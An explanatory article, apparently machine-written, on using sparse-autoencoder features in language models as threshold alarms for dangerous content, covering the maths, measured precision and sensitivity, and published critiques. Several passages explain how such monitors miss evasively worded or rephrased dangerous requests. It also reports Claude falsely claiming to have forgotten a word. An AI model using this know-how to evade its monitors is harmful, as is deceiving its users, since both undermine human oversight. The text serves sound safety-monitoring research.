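# Detecting dangerous content by thresholding interpretable features in language models

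## What a feature-based alarm is and what it must do

A feature-based alarm is a proposed kind of safety monitor for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It checks the numbers that a model computes between input and output, whereas an ordinary content filter checks the text that enters or leaves the model. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent, can split them into a large set of components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code or biological weapons. The alarm monitors one feature and sounds when the feature's response to a text passes a chosen level.

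### Concepts as directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, usually thousands long. A stack of layers then rewrites these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at one token after one layer is the model's activation there, written $\mathbf{x}$, and it marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. By the middle of the stack, the activation at the word "culture" can differ depending on whether the passage is about opera or anthrax.

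Individual neurons make poor alarms because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that such mixtures result from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in activation space, and the more strongly a concept is present, the further $\mathbf{x}$ extends along its direction. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere little as long as only a few are present at once.

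All of this is still a hypothesis, and its proponents have weakened it. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's informal research notes *Circuits Updates* (2024), accepts that some concepts may need several dimensions. He adds that a researcher who cares about one property chosen in advance can still expect a single direction for it, which is enough for an alarm.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the model's activations. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built three of them for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in March 2024. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each feature $i$:

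$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder's table of weights and $b_i$ is a constant. The result is the feature activation. It is never negative, and zero means that the feature is silent. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation. It starts from a fixed vector $\mathbf{c}$ and adds one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each of the $F$ features, in proportion to its feature activation:

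$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens of text:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \big( f_1 \|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2 \|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F \|\mathbf{d}_F\| \big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every unit of feature activation and pushes most features to zero on any given token. The penalty includes the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the feature's direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues multiply $f_i$ by that length before they call it a feature activation. The multiplication changes the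 units in which an operator would state a threshold, but not which texts cross it.

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still gives essentially the same encoder, decoder and loss, with ReLU as the usual activation function.

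The loss does not refer to harm or any other human concept. A person or another language model adds the label "biological weapons" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a feature responds most strongly and describing what they have in common.

### The alarm is a linear classifier

The alarm itself is one line. Pick a feature $i$ and a threshold $t$, and flag a text if $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t$ at any of its tokens. When $t$ is positive the ReLU drops out of this rule, because it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero, which falls short of $t$ anyway. So

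$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \iff \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i > t$$

The right-hand side describes a flat boundary that divides activation space in two, with the alarm sounding on one side. Such a rule is called a linear classifier. Interpretability researchers have long fitted linear classifiers to activations, under the name of linear probes, by collecting labelled examples of, say, harmful and harmless prompts and searching for the direction that best separates them. A single-feature alarm has the same form as a linear probe and takes the same amount of compute to run, since the operator needs only $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ and doesn't have to compute the millions of other features.

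A probe's direction comes from harm labels, whereas $\mathbf{w}_i$ comes from training an SAE to reconstruct activations with few active features. Templeton and colleagues count this as an advantage. An SAE only has to be trained once, and then one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a relevant feature, while a probe may need a purpose-built dataset for each concept. An SAE can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for. In a few case studies, they built probes from the same few examples that had led them to a feature, by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, and they could not interpret any of the resulting directions. They say this does not count against probes in general.

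The equivalence is also a reason to doubt that a feature will be better than a probe. A probe could have learned the feature's rule, so on any labelled dataset the best linear classifier is at least as accurate as the feature. The feature can be the better choice only if it is more accurate on text unlike the labelled data, if it is more convenient, or if a person can understand what it responds to.

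The alarm depends on the encoder's direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, although "the feature's direction" in the literature usually means the decoder's $\mathbf{d}_i$. In an independent replication published alongside the paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two, an angle of 60 degrees. He attributes the gap to their different roles, since the encoder has to detect a concept without interference from similar ones and the decoder has to represent it.

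The other detail is the floor at zero. A text that scores $-0.1$ before the ReLU and a text that scores $-9$ both end up with a feature activation of 0. The operator of a probe who wants to catch more can keep lowering the threshold and pay in false alarms. The operator of a feature has to stop at zero, and if the feature is silent on a dangerous text, no choice of $t$ will flag it. (One could threshold the raw score below zero instead. But researchers named the feature after the texts on which it fires, so the name is no guide to what happens down there.)

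Some SAEs do not fit this picture because they enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' scores. Suppose $k$ is 50 and a biological-weapons feature scores 2.0 at some token. If the fiftieth-largest score there is 1.5, the feature's activation is 2.0. If the fiftieth-largest score is 2.4, its activation is 0, even though $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ is the same in both cases. The boundary is therefore no longer flat, and the operator has to compute the whole encoder to know which side of it a text falls on.

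### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

An invented example fixes the terms. A monitor screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is 1%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are dangerous, and it comes to only 80 of 278, or 29%. The three rates and precision are tied together. With sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $a$ and base rate $\pi$,

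$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}$$

In this formula, precision depends heavily on the base rate, an effect that tends to be obscured in test sets. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a safety classifier trained on many features at once, with a threshold chosen to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The data consist of 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. With this even split, a monitor with perfect sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 95%. In the traffic shown in the table, the same monitor would flag 495 harmless prompts along with the 100 dangerous ones, reducing precision to 17%.

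An operator can set a threshold without choosing a target false-alarm rate. *ConceptGuard* (2025), a proposed guardrail against jailbreaks, tries setting it at a high percentile of the feature's activations, at their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and at the largest activation observed. None of these formulas includes sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, so the operator has to measure both afterwards.

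Researchers often summarise a classifier without choosing a threshold. They lower $t$ step by step, plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). This equals the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues explain in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An alarm can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable. A feature that fires on 60% of dangerous texts and on no harmless ones scores $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, but it misses at least 40% of dangerous texts at any threshold above zero.

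"Specificity" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In statistics, it is the share of harmless cases that a test doesn't flag, or one minus the false-alarm rate, which is 98% in the table. Anthropic's research notes define it as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the detector fires. This is roughly precision, which is 29% in the table.

The two senses of specificity can give very different figures in real data too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Even if the feature caught every Arabic token, it would fire on only about 0.03% of the others. Its specificity is therefore 81% in the interpretability sense and above 99.9% in the statistical sense. When an interpretability paper reports that a feature is specific,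 it means that the feature is usually correct when it fires, which leaves open how often it misses what it should detect.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of an alarm is about as old as the features. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of a good decomposition, though their model had a single layer and was far too weak to be dangerous. The proposal became concrete in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for developing biological weapons, for scam emails, and for themes related to deception, including secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. The features affected what the model wrote, rather than only correlating with a topic. Claude ordinarily refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when the scam-email feature was forced to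 ten times its maximum activation.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" expresses the hope that developers could one day reliably detect and stop very harmful behaviour, such as help with biological weapons, and know whether a model was lying. Its one case study of deception falls far short of that. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. One of the features active just before the reply represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers forced this feature to twice its maximum, Claude admitted that it still had the word. This is a good demonstration that the feature influences the answer, but thin evidence that it would work as an alarm, because the study used a single prompt and did not measure how often the feature is active when Claude is being honest.

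The paper states that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly so. It distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. It leaves open which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the designer of an alarm would need to know. It also reports that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity, partly because collecting an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult. Five months later, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested classifiers trained on many features and still described the detection of prompts about biological hazards as a "theorized use case".

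### Two demands on a monitor

Above all, a monitor for dangerous content must rarely miss it. False alarms cost money and annoy users, but an operator can pass flagged texts to a slower, more careful check. A text that the alarm misses is not checked again unless another safeguard catches it. People who want forbidden help also try more than once. If each of five rephrasings had an independent 80% chance of raising the alarm, at least one would get past it 67% of the time. At a sensitivity of 99%, this would fall to 5%. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns which wordings pass will succeed more often than these figures suggest.

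This requirement is somewhat less strict if the alarm is one of several safeguards. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues are interested in classifiers that read a model's internals partly because their failures might not correlate strongly with those of other protections, such as safety training and a developer's standing instructions to the model. That weak correlation would need separate evidence.

The other requirement is that $p(a)$, the chance that the concept is present when the feature activation is $a$, should rise smoothly with $a$. If $p(a)$ rises with $a$, the texts above any threshold are the riskiest ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same activation then catches more dangerous texts at the same false-alarm rate. If $p(a)$ falls over some range, a threshold can flag safer texts while missing riskier ones. A gradual rise lets the operator set the threshold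 $t$ to match a tolerable level of risk, perhaps low for biological weapons and higher for scam emails. If $p(a)$ jumped suddenly, the alarm would still work, but the operator would have little room to adjust it.

A feature can meet this second demand and fail the first. For example, its activations could be well graded whenever it fires, but it could fail to fire on a third of the cases that matter.

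Strong activations tend to match a feature's concept more reliably than weak ones, both in Claude 3 Sonnet and in the smaller models of *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The reason is less clear. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, which is what an alarm needs. They also suggest that a feature may respond most to central examples of its concept and weakly to related ideas. In that case, a request that describes a pathogen in roundabout terms could activate the feature only weakly even when its subject is clear.

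## What activation strength says about a concept's presence

To measure $p(a)$, the chance that a concept is present when its feature has activation $a$, researchers need a way to judge whether the concept is present without relying on the feature. A short program can check whether a word is in Arabic script, but no such program exists for abstract concepts like biological weapons or deception, so researchers have used human raters and other language models for these.

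### Concepts that a program can recognise

Bricken and colleagues started with the easy kind. Out of 4,096 features in their one-layer model, they picked four with sharply defined concepts: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, which encodes files as strings of letters and digits. They then gave each piece of text $s$ a score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

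The numerator is the probability of $s$ in text of the relevant kind, and the denominator is its probability in the dataset as a whole. A positive score means $s$ is more typical of that kind of text, such as DNA, than of text in general. The researchers modelled DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, so "GATC" has a probability of $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256, under the DNA hypothesis. If "GATC" made up one string in a million in the dataset (an invented figure), the ratio would be about 3,900 and the score 8.3. For the two scripts, they used the fixed blocks of characters that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, assigns to each.

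The share of scored tokens that were Arabic rose with the Arabic feature's activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The figure of 81% for all active tokens is an average across these activation levels.

The 25% looks worse than it is. Bayes' theorem splits the odds of presence into two factors, the odds before anyone looks at the feature and the weight of the evidence that the activation supplies. With base rate $\pi$,

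$$\frac{p(a)}{1-p(a)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(a \mid \text{present})}{P(a \mid \text{absent})}$$

Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so the prior odds that a token is Arabic are about 1 to 770. Raising the probability to 25% requires a likelihood ratio of about 250, and raising it to 98% requires about 38,000. Even the faintest activation of this feature is therefore strong evidence of Arabic, but three out of four such activations are on tokens that aren't Arabic, because Arabic is so rare.

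Like precision, $p(a)$ depends on the base rate. If Arabic were a hundred times rarer and the feature behaved as before, the chance of Arabic would fall from 25% to 0.3% at the bottom of the range and from 98% to about 33% at the top. An operator who measures $p(a)$ on a research dataset has to recalculate it for the base rate in the monitor's real traffic. That calculation still assumes that the harmless text in the traffic is similar to the harmless text in the dataset.

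A faulty scoring rule can also make a good feature look bad. The DNA feature often fired weakly on text that its rule did not count as DNA. When the researchers read a sample of these cases, the feature had correctly picked out DNA in all but two. The rule had failed on details such as the space in "TGG AGT". In one case the feature fired on the characters that introduce a sequence, just before the first letter of DNA, where it is useful for predicting what comes next. The base64 rule was too broad, since it also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The correlation between feature and rule was 0.8 for DNA and 0.38 for base64, but a good part of that gap comes from the rules.

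Most features represent concepts that a program can't define, such as text about fantasy games, as Bricken and colleagues point out. To test a broader sample, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons by hand without knowing which he was looking at. He divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and rated 412 intervals separately across 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, and the median neuron scored 0. Within a feature, the higher intervals fitted the overall interpretation better than the lower ones. So, at least in a very small model, the slope seen in Arabic script isn't limited to concepts that a program can define.

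### Concepts that need a judge

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues replaced the program with a language model. They chose four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, and drew roughly 1,000 activations of each from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, then rated how well the feature's label fitted the text at each activation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a replication on another model, gives the four levels of the rubric:

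| Score | How the feature relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Opus rated the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the label for all four features. At weaker activations, the ratings fell and the texts were less closely related to the label. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The brain sciences feature responded weakly to texts about psychology and philosophy. Weak activations of the transit feature included assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

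People usually name a feature after its strongest examples, so some of the agreement at high activations is built in, and the ratings at lower activations are a harder test. There are also fewer cases at high activations. If 50 of the 1,000 activations were strong and Opus approved all 50, the true error rate there could still be as high as 6%, because zero errors in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. The researchers also picked these four features because they had straightforward interpretations. They applied the rubric to randomly chosen features too, but they report only that these were significantly more specific than neurons, which is a weak standard for an alarm.

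The rubric measures relevance, which is looser than presence. An alarm for biological weapons should not count a text about vaccine storage as a success, even if the rubric gives it a 2. To get $p(a)$ for such an alarm, an operator would have to count only texts that contain the dangerous content itself, which would give a lower curve than counting related texts too.

The replication instead started with sentences picked to fit each of the four levels for a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", and measured how strongly the feature responded. Both the average and the maximum activation rose from each level to the next. This is encouraging, but it shows how strength depends on relatedness, whereas using the feature as an alarm requires inferring relatedness from strength. Averages can rise with each level even when activations for individual sentences overlap considerably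 between levels, and hand-picked sentences don't show how often each level occurs in natural text. The result also covers only one feature.

### Why weak activations drift

Templeton and colleagues offer five explanations for the drift and don't choose between them. The explanations matter to an operator because they imply different shapes for $p(a)$ and call for different remedies.

In the most convenient case, activation strength reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present, and $p(a)$ rises smoothly from low to high. An activation at half the maximum does not necessarily mean a 50% chance that the concept is present, but an operator could measure the curve once and then use it to convert each activation to a risk level.

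If activation strength measures how central an example is to a concept, it also varies smoothly, but with centrality rather than with the probability that the concept is present. Alcatraz is certainly not the Golden Gate Bridge, but the bridge feature responds to it because the two are related. A biological-weapons feature could likewise have the same low activation on a harmless article about vaccines and on an evasively worded request for help with a pathogen, and no threshold could separate the two. The bridge results seem to suggest that strength measures centrality more than confidence.

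The fault may instead lie in the SAE, whose simple encoder may be unable to separate neighbouring features cleanly. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested a version of this, in which the learned direction is at a slight angle to the right one. Suppose it is tilted 20 degrees towards an unrelated concept. The feature then picks up 94% of its own concept's strength (the cosine of 20 degrees) and 34% of the other's (the sine). Ignoring the encoder's constant, a concept at strength 10 produces an activation of 9.4 if it is the right one and 3.4 if it is the unrelated one. $p(a)$ is then low up to some level and high above it. The operator can set the threshold above that level, or train a better SAE.

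Some evidence favours this explanation, at least for small models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random start, and found an Arabic feature there whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's. The two agreed well on strong activations, but the second feature was more specific between 0 and 1. If weak responses to other text were simply part of how a language model represents Arabic script, the two features should have shared them. (The models differed as well as the SAEs, so the comparison can't place the blame on the SAE alone.)

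Interference would be harder to remove, because it arises in the language model. The model's directions for different concepts are only nearly perpendicular, so every active concept slightly shifts the reading along every other direction. If 300 other concepts were active at strength 10, each overlapping the monitored direction by a cosine of 0.02 with a random sign, their combined effect would typically be about 3.5. Activation strength is still useful despite this noise, because large chance sums are much rarer than small ones and $p(a)$ keeps rising with $a$. But the overlaps are fixed, so a combination of topics that raises the reading will do so every time it occurs, and a monitor that often processes that combination will repeat the same false alarm.

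Finally, the label may be slightly wrong. The transit feature's response to through-holes makes more sense if the feature tracks passages from one place to another. If so, the weak activations aren't errors, and the curve for the feature's true concept may be excellent, while the curve for the labelled concept could have almost any shape. The operator can correct the label by reading examples from the whole activation range, but the feature may then turn out to track something the operator doesn't want to monitor.

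*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) bears on these possibilities because its test doesn't use labels. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters, and sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles. A judge then saw five short texts, four from the same decile and one that did not activate the feature, and had to find the odd one out. Human judges were right 65% of the time on average across 56 features and 78% of the time on the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing.

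Language-model judges also did worse on weak activations, but still clearly better than chance. For the most interpretable features, their accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low deciles. Weak activations of a good feature therefore have something in common and are unlikely to be pure noise, but they may not share the labeled concept. For example, an intruder would be easy to spot among four texts about other tourist attractions, but those four texts would still be false alarms for a monitor meant to detect the Golden Gate Bridge.

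Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five texts activated the feature and the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, found a text from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These results don't fit a feature that simply switches on and off for a single concept, because strong and weak texts would then look alike and the model would have to guess in both cases. They also don't fit the idea that strength expresses a degree, since the model would then easily tell distant deciles apart whether the intruder was the strong text or the weak one.

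The researchers conclude that most features are not both on-off and specific to one concept, and they find no clear evidence that strength works as a scale either. Some of the lopsidedness may come from the judge, since a score below chance suggests that Llama was using the wrong cue. A cruder test, which compared texts by numerical summaries of their meaning, also found little difference between deciles except at the very top, but it largely ignores the particular token on which the feature fired. Overall, the top decile looks distinctive, and an operator has less reason to trust small differences in strength below it. These results come from a far smaller model than any for which an alarm for biological weapons would be needed.

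### Whether a feature deserves its name

How much weak activations matter depends partly on how common they are. Their frequency is central to the criticism in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues from Anthropic's own graph that Claude 3 Opus rated the Golden Gate Bridge feature irrelevant to the median text that activates it. It estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations. This figure is rough because it was read off the graph by eye, but there is little doubt that the label doesn't fit most activations. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is misleading because it describes an extreme case.

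The usual way of displaying features helps hide this. Researchers tend to show examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, so the top interval gets as much room on the page as the bottom one, even if it holds a tiny fraction of the cases. The post suggests printing that fraction beside each interval. Deciles, which Paulo and Belrose use, avoid the problem because each contains the same number of activations.

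The same point applies to alarms. A developer might decide to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. The feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, so this rule would produce too many false positives. Raising the threshold would fix that but cause false negatives.

The first half of this argument is less damaging than it sounds, because the threshold can be set above the median activation, and a feature that is reliable in its top tenth of activations can serve as an alarm there. The concept's rarity also explains some of the activations on irrelevant text. If one token in a million concerned the bridge and a weak activation made that a thousand times likelier, the chance would still be only about 0.1%, and Opus would rightly rate nearly all such texts as irrelevant. By contrast, 81% of the Arabic feature's active tokens were Arabic.

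A high threshold still helps only if dangerous texts mostly produce high activations, and we can't learn how many do by rating only texts on which the feature is active. Two simple measurements proposed in the post would begin to provide this information for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The first is to find every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plot the feature's activation on it. The second is to report the share of all tokens on which the activation exceeds each fraction of its maximum.

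One reason Templeton and colleagues give for not worrying much about weak activations is that the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. This is close to a mathematical fact in a one-layer model, where a feature's contribution to the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues concede that the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics.

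In the comments under the post, a former co-author of the post's writer makes a similar point and proposes weighting each activation by its strength. This can change whether a feature's label seems accurate. If a feature has 900 activations of strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 of strength 20 on the bridge, the label fits 10% of activations by count but 69% by weight (2,000 out of 2,900). The weighted figure is a fair description of what the feature does inside the model, but an alarm that sounded at any positive activation would still be wrong nine times in ten.

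The commenter still takes weak activations seriously. Removing them harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but it does some harm, so the model must be using them for something. The commenter suggests that the model might represent deception through weak activations of several other features that only together amount to deceiving, which would be a problem for an alarm built on one feature. The commenter also notes one piece of evidence against this. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. That feature seems to have carried much of the information by itself, at least in this example.

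The paper's remaining reply is that rounding small activations to zero makes a feature more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. The post's author makes a similar suggestion in the comments, which is to hide activations below about 50% of a feature's maximum. For an alarm, this is the same as raising the threshold, so it removes weak true alarms along with weak false ones. The reconstruction error can't show this loss because it is averaged over all text, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens could lose every weak activation without visibly changing the average.

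### Strength that comes from something else

Reconstruction scores have a further weakness, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced in ten open models. Many language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often regardless of what the text is about. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all the variance in activations. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and earn a high score while doing much worse on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

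$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

In OpenAI's older model GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97 and the ratio is about 33. Its SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance overall but left about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If rounding destroyed another tenth of the variance outside that direction, the overall score would drop by only 0.3 percentage points. In Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

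It is unclear how far this objection applies to the claim about Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. If the true figure was close to that, no single well-reconstructed direction can have dominated the variance as one does in GPT-2, and the objection does not apply to the reply about rounding.

The same paper describes features whose strength is largely unrelated to any concept. In each SAE, a few features align closely with the dominant direction, and another 38 to 106, about 1% of those in use, jointly reconstruct it. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features fire almost exclusively at the marker that opens a text. A high activation there reflects the token's position, and a label based on the accompanying words would depend on which texts happened to be sampled.

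Selecting features by their effect on the model can favor features that appear in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) but not in another trained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in the other SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In models with this problem, a feature's importance to predictions is therefore a poor guide to whether it tracks something stable. The two Gemma models from Google did not show the problem.

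The reversal also depends on the type of SAE. It appeared in TopK SAEs and several other variants, but not in SAEs that combine a ReLU with a penalty on the size of activations. Anthropic used that design in both of its studies, so this finding gives no reason to doubt the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge results. When such a penalty was added to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

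The ordinary features are also less stable than their labels suggest. Even after Delisle and Tan separated out the dominant direction, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred from one training run to another. An operator who retrains an SAE may find a feature with the same label but a different curve, so they have to measure $p(a)$ again before reusing the old threshold.

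## How a threshold turns activation into a verdict

The curve $p(a)$ describes how far an operator can trust an alarm once it sounds. Even a perfect measurement of $p(a)$ doesn't determine sensitivity, because sensitivity also depends on the dangerous texts that don't trigger the alarm.

### What the curve leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let $P(a)$ be the share of all cases, dangerous or not, in which the feature has activation $a$. Among the cases that contain the concept, the share with activation $a$ is

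$$P(a \mid \text{present}) = \frac{p(a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a' \ge 0} p(a')\,P(a')}$$

Adding this up over every level above the threshold $t$ gives the sensitivity:

$$s(t) = \frac{\sum_{a > t} p(a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a \ge 0} p(a)\,P(a)}$$

The denominator is the base rate. The numerator and denominator both weight the curve by the number of cases at each activation level, and the denominator includes level zero. Templeton and colleagues plotted how often each positive activation occurs, next to the rubric ratings, but left out the zeros, so readers can't calculate the denominator from their graphs.

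In an invented example, a feature activates 1,000 times. Fifty activations are strong, and all 50 are relevant to the concept. The other 950 are weak, and only 190 of them (20%) are relevant. A plot of $p(a)$ looks excellent at high activations, and a threshold that keeps only the strong ones has a precision of 100%, but it finds only 50 of the 240 relevant cases, or about 21%.

That figure excludes cases where the feature does not activate. Suppose there are 999,000 of them. If one in 10,000 is relevant, they add about 100 missed cases and sensitivity drops to 15%. At one in 1,000, they add about 1,000 and sensitivity drops to 4%. Either rate of relevant cases would look like zero on a graph. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a rater would have to read about 30,000 of these cases and find no relevant ones.

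### When weak activations matter

Raising the threshold in this example discards 190 relevant activations. The harm depends first on whether they come from dangerous content. A monitor for biological weapons loses nothing by ignoring them if they come from text that is only related to the topic, but if they come from requests for help with a pathogen, it misses four-fifths of the content it is meant to detect.

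The share of relevant texts that the high threshold catches also depends on how the 190 weak tokens are distributed, because one strong token is enough to flag a text. If all 190 occur in the same 50 texts as the strong ones, the threshold catches every relevant text. If each of the 240 tokens comes from a different text, it catches 21% of the texts, even though the activations are the same.

The same text may contain some tokens that activate a feature weakly and others that activate it strongly. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that concept features commonly fire at scattered positions across a passage and do not vary smoothly from one token to the next. A weak activation at one mention of a pathogen is therefore a poor guide to the activation at the next mention. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that a model's reliable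 evidence for a concept lies in the highest activations, which would favour a high threshold. This may be less true of SAE features. The paper's tentative explanation is that the sparsity penalty shrinks strong activations, which reduces their contrast with moderate ones and spreads the evidence over more tokens.

Weak activations undermine detection when even the strongest activation in a dangerous text is weak. An operator can check for this by recording the maximum activation for each text in a collection of dangerous texts, but not by rating individual tokens.

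### A million prompts

A second invented example includes the base rate. A monitor screens 1,000,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous, and the operator considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Dangerous prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Middle | 75 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| Any activation above zero | 90 | about 20,000 | 0.45% |

The number of false alarms per additional catch rises steeply as the threshold falls. Lowering it from high to middle adds 35 catches and 990 false alarms, so about one in 29 of the newly flagged prompts is dangerous. Lowering it further, to flag any firing at all, adds 15 catches and 19,000 false alarms, or about one in 1,270. For this feature, $p(a)$ rises all the way, from 0.001% at zero through 0.08% and 3.4% to 80%, but the high threshold still misses 60 dangerous prompts.

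No threshold above zero catches the last ten dangerous prompts, because the feature's activation on them is zero. Its activation is also zero on 979,900 harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to zero would catch the ten, but it would also flag the rest of the million prompts.

Researchers use the lowest threshold when they evaluate SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data whose true features are known, computes precision and recall by counting a feature as firing whenever its activation exceeds zero. This is a sensible way to compare SAEs, but an operator who blocked prompts by the same rule would be using the threshold in the bottom row of the table.

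Choosing between the rows requires a price for each error. If missing a dangerous prompt is as bad as $C$ false alarms, flagging a prompt is worthwhile when

$$p(a) > \frac{1}{1 + C}$$

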